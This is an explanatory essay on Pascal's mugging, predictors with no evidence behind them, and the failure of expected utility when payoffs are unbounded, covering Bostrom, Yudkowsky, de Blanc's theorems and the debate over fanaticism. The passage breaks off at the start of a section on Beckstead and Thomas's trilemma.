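# Pascal's mugging and improbable predictors: how to weigh vast payoffs from agents for whom there is no evidence

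## The wager, the mugger and the perfect predictor

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory about very small probabilities of very large payoffs. A stranger with no credentials promises an enormous benefit, or threatens an enormous harm, and asks for something trivial in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying. Yet anyone who weighs outcomes by multiplying their probability by their value can end up complying, because the stranger can name a payoff large enough to outweigh its low probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it to academic journals in 2009. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that belief in God is prudent however unlikely it is that God exists.

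A related puzzle concerns predictors, hypothetical agents that foresee what a person will choose and reward or punish them accordingly. Philosophers usually imagine a predictor with a long record of success. But one can also imagine a predictor that nobody has ever met, suppose it would give a vast reward, and ask whether the mere possibility that it exists should change what anyone does. This case is very close to Pascal's mugging, except that no mugger makes the offer.

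Philosophers have not agreed on an answer to either puzzle. Some accept that a tiny chance of a vast payoff should be weighted at its full expected value. Others hold that opposite possibilities cancel out, that the probability has to shrink as the promised payoff grows, that value has an upper limit, or that one may ignore probabilities below a certain size.

### Bets and evidence

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, and the standard theory of rational choice is that one should pick the act for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates the sum with a game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. To someone who values every dollar alike, heads is worth 2 (three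 dollars won, less the one paid) and tails is worth −1, so the expected utility of playing is

(2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Staying out is worth 0, so one should play. If the prize drops to two dollars, the sum for playing is also 0, and either choice is fine.

The expected half a dollar is an average over many tosses, and no single toss pays that amount. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) recommends maximising expected reward for an agent with arbitrarily many tries. A mugger makes only one offer, but the usual theory also applies to single choices, and the muggings below rely on this.

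The probabilities in the sum have to come from somewhere. A prior is the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence at hand into account. The likelihood ratio measures what the evidence adds: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

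odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality figures as an example. Of about 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, some 2.4 million died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen one died were roughly 1 to 114. Being 75 or older was about ten times more common among those who died than among those who lived, so learning that the person was that old raises the odds to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8 per cent. Two people who start from different priors can still agree on the factor of ten. In the cases this report covers, the difficulty is mostly that nobody knows how to set the prior and the evidence hardly changes it.

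### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, left his argument in unfinished notes, which editors published after his death as the *Pensées*. Earlier writers had tried to prove that God exists, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pascal sought to show that one ought to believe in God for prudential reasons, because belief is the best bet. The modern form of the argument is a decision table with a row for each choice and a column for each way the world might be.

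| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The infinity sign stands for salvation. The other three entries are finite, and nothing else about them matters. Let p be the probability that God exists. Then

expected utility of wagering for God = (∞ × p) + f₁(1 − p) = ∞,

expected utility of wagering against God = f₂p + f₃(1 − p), which is finite.

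Any positive fraction of infinity is still infinity, so the size of p makes no difference. Wagering has the higher expected value by the same infinite margin whether a person puts the chance at one in two or one in a trillion, and in Pascal's words "there is no time to hesitate, you must give all". Only a probability of exactly zero blocks the calculation, and one of the argument's premises rules that out.

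The table itself is easier to attack. Critics have added rows and columns for rival gods who reward the opposite behaviour, an objection taken up again in the discussion of cancellation, and some have denied that anything could be infinitely valuable. The arithmetic can also be done so that p still affects the result. *Evaluating the Infinite*, a 2025 treatment of infinite value, represents the prize as an infinite quantity multiplied by p. A likelier heaven is then worth more than a less likely one, although any real chance of heaven still outweighs every finite stake.

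Someone who rejects infinite utility can reject the wager on that ground, but the same objection does not work against a prize that is finite but very large.

### The mugger

The later of the two founding versions is easier to follow. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun meets Pascal in a dark alley and offers to bring him double the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal declines, and declines again when offered ten times the contents. When pressed, he puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. At that probability, the offer would have an expected value of twice the wallet's contents. But the wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal sees that a mugger who might conceivably return with 100 livres is much less likely to return with 20,000.

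So the mugger changes the terms. The mugger now claims to have magical powers, as an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension", and asks for a single probability: that the powers are real and that the mugger will use them to keep any promise made that night, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. They agree that the wallet is worth one happy day of life. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which is 10¹⁸, and the sum is short:

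10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days.

Pascal stands to gain 99 days in expectation, after subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would have been enough to break even. Pascal then raises an objection that works against the wager, that he has doubts about the mathematics of infinity. The mugger replies that the offer involves no infinite values, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

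By then Pascal had conceded that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that risk and delay make no difference to him. Baumann (2009), replying in the same issue of *Analysis*, points out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has committed to a probability, and so can always pick one that is large enough. This order does seem decisive. When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered his estimate as the promise grew, but for happy days he gave a single estimate in advance to cover every promise. It is unclear why he should not have kept lowering it.

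Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, had already given a reason to doubt that this would be enough. In his version, someone demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The Matrix here is a computer simulation that contains our world and is run by someone outside it.

The arrow notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and each added arrow repeats the operation with one fewer arrow. So 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27; 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987; and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

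A fourth arrow repeats the third in the same way. For comparison, Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, calculated that fewer than 10¹²⁵ boxes, each smaller than a proton, would fill a cube 40 billion light years across. He thought 10↑↑↑↑3 was probably beyond human comprehension, but noted that "almost all finite numbers are larger than this".

The mugging depends on how briefly such a number can be written down. Yudkowsky had in mind a way of setting priors devised by Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory. If the shortest computer program that expresses a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the probability. This complexity prior makes precise the old preference for simple explanations, with simplicity measured by length of description. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with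 a random thousand-digit number. A one-line program can print the 9s, but a program that prints the random number has to contain all thousand digits.

The prior gives every hypothesis that a computer could express a probability above zero, which its defenders regard as a virtue. Rathmanner and Hutter trace this to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every theory that is consistent with the data. An agent using this prior therefore gives the mugger's claim a nonzero probability before the mugger has spoken, much as Pascal's premise about p does for God's existence.

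Yudkowsky was careful not to overstate the probability that the threat is real. The English phrase "magic powers from outside the Matrix" is short, but a program for it would have to specify a simulated world, an outside computer able to run simulations of any finite size, and a channel between that computer and the person making the threat. The program is long, so the prior probability is tiny. But even if that probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, he suggested, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

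A rough check supports his claim. The Bible has a few million letters, so multiplying a number by the fraction removes a few million digits. A tower of only four 3s, which is 3↑↑4, already has about 3.6 trillion digits, so losing a few million would barely shorten it. That tower is itself tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3, and the number in the threat is larger still.

Nor does it help to make the prior somewhat stricter about size. Suppose that each additional arrow costs ten more bits of program. Then each arrow divides the probability by 1,024. Meanwhile the second arrow takes the number of victims from 27 to 7.6 trillion, and the third takes it to a tower 7.6 trillion levels high. The penalty for describing a bigger threat is modest and steady, and the growth in the threat is neither. Choosing another programming language changes little, since a program in one ordinary language can run in another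 with the help of an interpreter of fixed length, and this shifts every prior by at most a fixed factor. The complexity prior also takes no account of how long a program runs or how much memory it uses, so simulating all those people costs the hypothesis nothing beyond the few symbols that state their number. (There is always a larger number a few bits further on, which causes separate trouble for anyone who tries to add up all such possibilities.)

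The two versions therefore fit together. Bostrom's arithmetic requires the probability to stay fixed while the promised payoff grows. Yudkowsky argues that the payoff will outgrow even a falling probability, if the probability falls only as fast as the description lengthens. His argument applies to one family of priors. A person who sets probabilities in some other way can escape it, but must then explain what that way is and why it isn't just a device for refusing muggers.

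Yudkowsky offered no solution. He allowed that the deaths might be exactly as likely if one pays as if one refuses, in which case the threat gives no reason to do either. But he thought that any difference in likelihood, however small, would outweigh every ordinary consideration once multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. His practical concern was an artificial intelligence built to reason by some workable approximation of Solomonoff's method, because a program that only calculates would lack the human instinct to dismiss the mugger unless its designers knew what to put in. He would not pay the mugger himself: "I'd sooner question my grasp of "rationality" than give five dollars".

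### The predictor

The best-known predictor in philosophy appears in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). One box holds 1,000 dollars, a second holds either a million dollars or nothing, and a person may take both boxes or only the second. A being has already predicted the choice, and it put the million in the second box only if it foresaw that the person would take that box alone. There are good arguments for both choices. People who take one box almost always leave rich, but the contents are already fixed, so both boxes together always hold 1,000 dollars more than the second alone. Of the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* readers sent about the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, as Nozick reported in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Philosophers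 still haven't settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that both sides can agree that a person who expects to face the problem has reason to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, even if taking both is rational once the boxes are in place.

Nozick's being has earned its place in the calculation. He stipulates that it has often predicted correctly before, and that one has enormous confidence in it. Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) names the predictor Omega and gives it a record of 100 correct predictions in 100 observed games. Bayes' rule shows how much that is worth. Compare the hypothesis that Omega can really predict people with the hypothesis that it guesses by flipping a coin. A coin-flipper would get 100 right in a row with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the likelihood ratio is about 10³⁰. Someone who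 began with the same one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the mugger would finish with odds of about 100 trillion to one in favour of Omega. (A conjuror who secretly empties the box after the choice would produce the same record, and the 100 games do nothing to rule that out.)

Suppose instead that the predictor has no track record, and somebody merely points out that a being could exist that reads minds and will reward, beyond anything in human experience, everyone who would have done as it wished. No one has seen it predict anything, so there is no evidence to update on, and the odds stay at their prior value. The mugger's word is hardly better evidence, since a liar would say the same thing. Pascal's wager assumes only that the probability p of God's existence is greater than zero. Some writers also ask whether one should adopt a policy now towards predictors one may never meet, as in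 counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for payment because of what it would have given had a coin landed the other way. To answer that question, or to respond to the mugger, one must first decide how much weight to give an agent when the only thing in its favour is that somebody can describe it.

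## Why expected utility gives no answer when payoffs have no upper limit

An agent that pays the mugger loses five dollars, or a wallet. If its utility has no upper limit, calculating expected utility can lead to a much worse problem, because the expected utilities of all its acts may be infinite or undefined. The agent then has no reason to prefer any act to any other, even if it never meets a mugger.

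### Infinite prizes

In Pascal's table, wagering for God has infinite expected utility and wagering against God has a finite one. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed an objection from earlier work by Jeffrey and Duff: other acts reach infinity too. Suppose that a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite amount) = ∞,

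which is exactly what wagering outright is worth. Wagering only if a die lands six does just as well, and so does wagering only if a meteor quantum-tunnels through the side of a mountain.

Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies, but the objection also applies without coins or dice. A person who ignores the wager and goes for a beer has some chance of coming to believe in God later, and so does a committed devil-worshipper. Either chance is enough to make the sum infinite, so everything either of them might do has the same expected utility. Hájek concludes that the wager is invalid as it stands, since someone could accept all its premises and still have no reason to prefer wagering to going for a beer.

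One repair is to add a tie-breaking rule that among acts of infinite value, one should choose the act most likely to win the prize. Another is to replace ∞ with infinite numbers of different sizes. Hájek uses John Conway's surreal numbers, in which half of the infinite number ω is smaller than ω, so the coin toss is worth less than wagering outright. Chen and Rubio (2021) prove in *Surreal Decisions* that a linear utility function with the usual expected-utility form can represent preferences in such a theory. The surreal numbers also include infinitesimals, which are smaller than every ordinary fraction. A sceptic who gives God's existence the probability 1/ω gets an expected prize of ω × 1/ω = 1, which is finite and needn't outweigh other payoffs.

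The simplest repair is to make the prize finite. Hájek imagines a heaven just good enough that even the most sceptical person who gives God a positive probability ought to wager. This restores the ranking, because half of a finite number is less than the whole, so the coin toss is worth less than wagering outright. The mugger uses more or less the same method. But it relies on there being a largest prize, so the problem returns if every prize is finite but there is always a larger one.

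### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game of this kind in 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, and if that happens on flip n the player wins a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* adds up the expected utility term by term:

(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

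Each further flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so each adds 1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. Yet three in four players win no more than 4 units. Early writers replied that money is worth less to people the more of it they have. This reply works when the prizes are set in money but not when they are set in utility, since one can always raise the amount of money enough to make up for its declining value.

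The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised the more practical objection that anyone who offers this game is a liar, because no bank is large enough to honour it. This objection doesn't resolve the paradox, and it wouldn't help Pascal against his mugger either. If there is any positive probability that the offer is genuine, accepting it has infinite expected utility. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson call the paradox contagious because it affects every choice that has any chance of leading to the game.

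An infinite expectation also leads to odd choices about finite prizes. Any prize a player wins is worth less than the ticket was, so a player who has just won a million units ought to give them back for another turn. Suppose someone owns one of two tickets for separate plays of the game. Whatever the first ticket pays, its owner would prefer to swap the winnings for the second ticket, even for a fee of one unit. The owner knows this before any coin has landed, so it seems to follow that the owner should pay the fee and swap now. But the two tickets are alike, so swapping just wastes a unit. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that preferences like these violate an infinite version of the sure-thing principle, the rule that someone who would prefer an option whatever the answer to some question should prefer it before learning the answer. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane,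 in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, find a related problem, which is that coherent preferences sometimes have to rank one gamble above another although both offer the same prizes at the same probabilities.

### The Pasadena game

At least the St Petersburg sum always comes to infinity, in whatever order one adds its terms. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, changed the prizes so that even this fails. In their Pasadena game the player wins 2ⁿ/n units if the first head comes on an odd-numbered flip, and pays 2ⁿ/n units if it comes on an even-numbered one. Taken flip by flip, the expected utility is

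1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each win, and the sum is half of that:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + … = ½ ln 2.

The terms can give any total, depending on the order in which they are added. The total of the wins (1 + ⅓ + ⅕ + …) grows without limit, and so does the total of the losses. To reach 100, one adds wins until the running total passes 100, then losses until it drops below 100, then more wins, and so on. The terms shrink toward zero, so the running total closes in on 100.

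The rules of the Pasadena game don't fix an order for adding up its payoffs, though the order of the coin flips might look natural. Nover and Hájek ask the reader to imagine the rules written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome, which is dropped and picked up in a different order. The game is the same, but someone who adds up the probability-weighted payoffs from the top of the stack can now get a different answer. They also describe an Altadena game, in which every payoff is one dollar higher than in the Pasadena game. The Altadena game is plainly better, but expected utility can't rank it higher because neither game has an expected utility. Sprenger and Heesen report in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that the standard axioms even allow an agent to prefer the Pasadena game.

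Even a small chance of playing the Pasadena game can also leave an ordinary option without an expected utility. Hájek and Smithson imagine someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If each dinner carries a minute chance of ending in the game, neither has an expected utility, and the person can't use expected utility to choose between them. An agent that uses the complexity prior has no way to avoid such chances, even if other agents may not need to take them seriously.

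### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved this in two short papers. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that faces an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number and gets a whole number back, and it values some outputs more than others. It has tried a finite number of inputs and is now considering a new one, k. The theorem has three assumptions:

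- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. In other words, there is a mechanical rule that takes any program for such a function and returns a positive number no greater than the function's probability. The complexity prior has a floor like this, set by the length of the program.
- Utility is unbounded, and a program can find outputs whose utility is as large as one likes. (Strictly, the size of the utility, positive or negative, is never below some unbounded computable function.)

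The expected utility of trying k is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's probability times the utility of the output it predicts. De Blanc proves that this sum never converges.

The proof compares two rates of growth. Put all possible programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when given k. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that some computable function were at least as large as B from some point on. Adding a large enough constant would make it larger than B everywhere. A program could then look up its own place m in the list and output the new function's value at m. But B(m) is at least as large as that program's output, which contradicts the new function being larger than B everywhere.

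Next, de Blanc turns each program into a hypothesis about the unknown function. The hypothesis agrees with every result so far, and for any new input it predicts an output whose utility is at least as large in size as the number that the program produces. The conversion is mechanical and adds only a fixed amount of code. So the floor under the new hypothesis's probability is also computable, and one can compute a whole number q(n) such that all the hypotheses made from the first n programs have a probability of at least 1/q(n). B overtakes q infinitely often, because q is computable. Each time it does, the program that set the record B(n) supplies a hypothesis for which

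probability × size of utility ≥ (1/q(n)) × B(n) ≥ 1.

The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, and no such sum can settle on a finite value.

If the list runs from short programs to long ones, the nth program has about log₂ n bits and a prior of roughly 1/n. This prior falls slowly and predictably as n grows, while the payoff can grow faster than any computable function. The mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 is less extreme, since a program could in principle compute it.

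More evidence doesn't help, because every one of these hypotheses already fits everything the agent has observed. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes its next action given everything that has happened so far, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. Utility is "computably unbounded from above" if a program can read the opening stretch of some of these sequences and return a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and if these minimums have no upper limit. The expected utility of every policy is then either +∞ or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded from below, every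 policy's expected utility is either −∞ or undefined, and if utility is computably unbounded in both directions, it is always undefined. Even if every policy had an expected utility of +∞, the agent could not rank them, as with Hájek's beer drinker. De Blanc concludes that such an agent has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility".

The difference in payoff between handing over five dollars and refusing has no expected value either. The environments in the 2009 proof deliver their huge payoffs whatever the agent does, so they might drop out when the agent compares the two policies. But the agent also has to consider environments that deliver huge payoffs only if it hands over the money, and others that do so only if it refuses, and the same construction works for both kinds.

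De Blanc lists four ways out. The first is to let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. He says the assumption that it depends only on perceptions is perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Without this assumption the theorem no longer applies, but the expected utility sums may still fail to converge. I expect a similar argument to apply, because Yudkowsky's threat concerns people the victim will never see, and a program can specify a number of people as easily as a number on a screen.

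The second way out is to use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Its utility is unbounded and its expected utilities are all finite, but it is hard to see why anyone would want such a utility function. The third is to consider fewer hypotheses, which requires some principle for leaving out the rest. A prior that falls in proportion to the promised payoff, as under the leverage penalty, avoids the problem differently, because it has no computable lower bound. The fourth and simplest way out is to bound the utility function.

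More recent theory has in effect taken the fourth way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weights computable environments by a complexity prior and maximises expected reward. They allow it other utility functions and prove that it has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to total utility. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions, a continuous utility function is always bounded, but a bounded one doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. In one of their examples, the agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. The reward is always below 1, but waiting one more step always increases it and waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

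### A small example

A much less extreme case shows the problem in practice. An agent must pay or refuse, and it considers hypotheses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hypothesis n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probabilities add up to 1. If hypothesis n is true and n is odd, paying brings 3ⁿ units of utility and refusing brings nothing. If n is even, the payoffs are swapped. Hypothesis n therefore adds 2⁻ⁿ × 3ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ to the expected utility of one act or the other.

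| Hypotheses counted | Expected utility of paying | Expected utility of refusing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 | Pay |
| 1 to 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | Refuse |
| 1 to 3 | 4.88 | 2.25 | Pay |
| 1 to 4 | 4.88 | 7.31 | Refuse |
| 1 to 5 | 12.47 | 7.31 | Pay |
| 1 to 6 | 12.47 | 18.70 | Refuse |

If the agent counts every hypothesis on the list, both acts have infinite expected utility, so they tie. If it counts only finitely many, the last one counted determines which act has the higher expected utility. An agent that ignores hypotheses less likely than one in 1,000 stops at the ninth and pays. If it lowers the threshold to one in 2,000, it also counts the tenth and refuses. At one in 4,000, it switches back to paying. The difference between the acts grows as the agent counts more hypotheses, from about 24 units in favour of paying to 34 in favour of refusing, and then to 52 in favour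 of paying.

The result also depends on the order in which the agent counts the hypotheses. Counting two odd hypotheses for every even one favors paying more and more strongly as the count continues, while reversing that ratio increasingly favors refusing. A real machine that approximated Solomonoff's method would have to stop counting at some point, so its choice could depend on how many programs it had time to examine.

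### Ranking gambles without a finite expectation

Several philosophers have tried to compare such gambles without giving each a finite expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Colyvan proposes taking the difference between two acts in each possible state, multiplying it by the state's probability, and adding up the results. This method can compare the St Petersburg game with one that always pays one unit more, because the weighted differences add up to 1. It fails when the prizes include tickets for the St Petersburg game, because the sum then contains ∞ − ∞. It doesn't help in the small example either, because the weighted differences form the series 1.5 − 2.25 + 3.375 − …, which has no sum.

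Kenny Easwaran instead considers many plays of the Pasadena game. If a large enough number of plays is fixed in advance, their average payoff will very probably be close to ln 2, which Easwaran takes to be the fair price of a single game. Sprenger and Heesen object that this price makes sense only if one may ignore the unlikely cases in which the average is far from ln 2. But someone who may ignore unlikely cases could ignore only the disastrous ones, which would make the game infinitely good, or only the wonderful ones, which would make it infinitely bad. This seems right as an objection to pricing a single game. In the small example there isn't even a long-run average to use, because the largest single payoff after N plays is typically around N^1.6, which is enough to swamp the average.

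*Evaluating the Infinite* presents the most ambitious of these methods, which gives divergent sums exact infinite values. It treats the whole list of running totals as a new kind of number, a hyperreal, whereas the usual method looks for the number that the totals approach. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and this list is the infinite number ω (a different construction from Conway's ω). The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then 2ω, exactly twice as large. A half chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it for certain. The value of a chance of heaven also scales with its probability, which answers Hájek's objection to the wager.

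The order of the terms still matters. The St Petersburg game is worth ω if it is added up flip by flip, but only about log₂ ω, which is infinitely smaller, if it is added up through every possible level of utility in turn, as the paper prefers. Sums that alternate between positive and negative totals are also a problem. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, and whether this list is a positive or a negative number depends on whether the odd or the even positions count as decisive. The construction requires a choice between them, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. *Evaluating the Infinite* accepts only the comparisons that come out the same under every such choice, so it leaves the sign of this sum indeterminate. In the small example, paying and refusing also alternate in the lead at every step, so the method doesn't rank them.

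Hyperreals make no difference against a single mugger, because the offer to Pascal involves only finite numbers and his calculation comes out the same. The paper treats it as a problem that even a tiny chance of heaven still outweighs the alternatives, and points out that Bostrom's case raises a similar problem with finite stakes. It tentatively suggests that the answer lies in limits on how much morality can demand of people. Such limits might excuse someone from giving up five dollars to save strangers, but they are less useful to Pascal, who is trying to decide what would be best for himself.

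Pascal may keep his wallet if his options are judged by stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) examines a theory that rules out an option only when another dominates it. Under this theory, an agent offered the Pasadena game or a sure 100 units may choose either, since neither dominates. The same is true of the mugger's offer, because paying gives Pascal a better chance of a vast reward, while refusing gives him a better chance of ending the night with at least the contents of his wallet. He may therefore refuse or pay. Applied to one choice in isolation, the test is too permissive to settle much, since it would also let him turn down a 99 per cent chance of a million livres for the certainty of one livre.

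## The view that a tiny chance of a vast payoff counts in full

Some philosophers accept conclusions like the one that Pascal was right to hand over his wallet. On their view, the arithmetic that gave him 99 days in expectation was sound, and anyone who thinks he should have walked away is giving a small chance too little weight.

The usual name for this view is fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as follows. Take any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v. Then there is some finite value V, large enough that

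V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than v for certain.

The prize V can depend on the probability ε and on v, so a fanatic needn't think the same prize is worth pursuing at every probability, and may ask for a bigger one if the probability halves. But however low the probability, a fanatic must accept that some prize would be big enough. That is enough for the mugger, who hears Pascal's probability before he chooses the prize.

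This view is weaker than the rule that one should maximise expected value. Given a choice between saving one person for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of saving many, someone who multiplies lives by probabilities will take the gamble only if it could save more than 1,000 people. A more cautious person, who multiplies the square root of the number of lives by the probability, will take it only if it could save more than a million. Both are fanatics, because however small the probability, each would take the gamble if it could save enough people.

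The 0 in the definition only marks the worse outcome, which could be that nothing happens, a world full of happy people, or one full of misery. So if a fanatic could guarantee a good future for everyone on Earth, there would be some even better future for which they would have to prefer a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of achieving it and extinction otherwise.

### Dyson's wager

Wilkinson's central example is a donor choosing how to give away $2,000. Giving it to a charity that distributes bednets will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The alternative is to fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed this kind of computing. The universe probably doesn't have the right structure for it, but if it does, positronium computers could run human minds living blissful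 lives forever. There is a tiny chance that this one donation makes the difference between infinitely many such lives and none.

Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the bednets saved a billion people. If fanaticism is true, the payoff doesn't have to be infinite, because at that probability some finite number of blissful lives is better than one life saved for certain. Infinitely many would be better still. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is the better option.

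Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These findings show that people dismiss small chances much too readily, but not that every chance should count, however small. Someone who weighs a 1 per cent chance correctly might still refuse to act on a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

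The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and too briefly for such gambles to average out. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for their own sake, as Pascal did. But how well the world goes depends on countless choices by different agents, and Wilkinson expects fanatical gambles to succeed eventually if enough agents take them. This reply seems weak in the case of Dyson's wager, because if the universe has the wrong structure, every donation to positronium research fails, however many donors there are.

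### Fifty thousand trades

A better argument for fanaticism starts with trades that almost anyone would accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

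| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks favorable, and each raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. Yet after the devil has spent an hour persuading the person to keep trading, the person has exchanged a certain year of life for an almost worthless ticket, and dies that night.

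Wilkinson turns the story into a continuum argument, which originates with Beckstead. The first premise is that some small proportional loss of probability is always worth accepting for a big enough increase in the prize. More precisely, there is a fixed fraction r, slightly below 1, such that for any prize with any probability p, some larger prize with probability r × p is better. The second premise is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

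The argument starts with a sure gain. By the premise about trades, some larger gain with probability r is better, some still larger gain with probability r² is better than that, and so on, until after n steps the gain is enormous and its probability is rⁿ. Since r is below 1, rⁿ eventually falls below any positive ε. With r = 0.999, it takes about 230,000 trades for the probability to fall below one in 10¹⁰⁰. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the sure gain, as fanaticism requires.

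The argument works only if r stays fixed. If the acceptable loss started at 0.1 per cent and halved with each trade, the chance would never fall below about 99.8 per cent, however many trades the devil offered.

Wilkinson regards this as the least compelling of the arguments for fanaticism, since one can deny that some such trade is always worth making. But that denial can make the ranking of options depend on scale. Suppose that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving people is never better than saving 1,000 for certain, however many it might save, but is better than saving one person for certain if it might save enough people. Then multiplying the numbers in both options by 1,000 stops the gamble from being better, although the probabilities and proportions haven't changed. Wilkinson finds this hard to accept in ethics, where the thousandth life saved should count for as much as the first.

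Suppose instead that no prize at one in a billion is better than a certain benefit, however small. Then there must be a sharp break somewhere between one in a billion and certainty. We can find two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that saving all of humanity at the lower one is no better than curing a headache at the higher one. People who put an upper limit on utility accept the dependence on scale, and people who ignore probabilities below a cut-off accept the break.

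### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. They don't conclude from the devil's trades that fanaticism is true.

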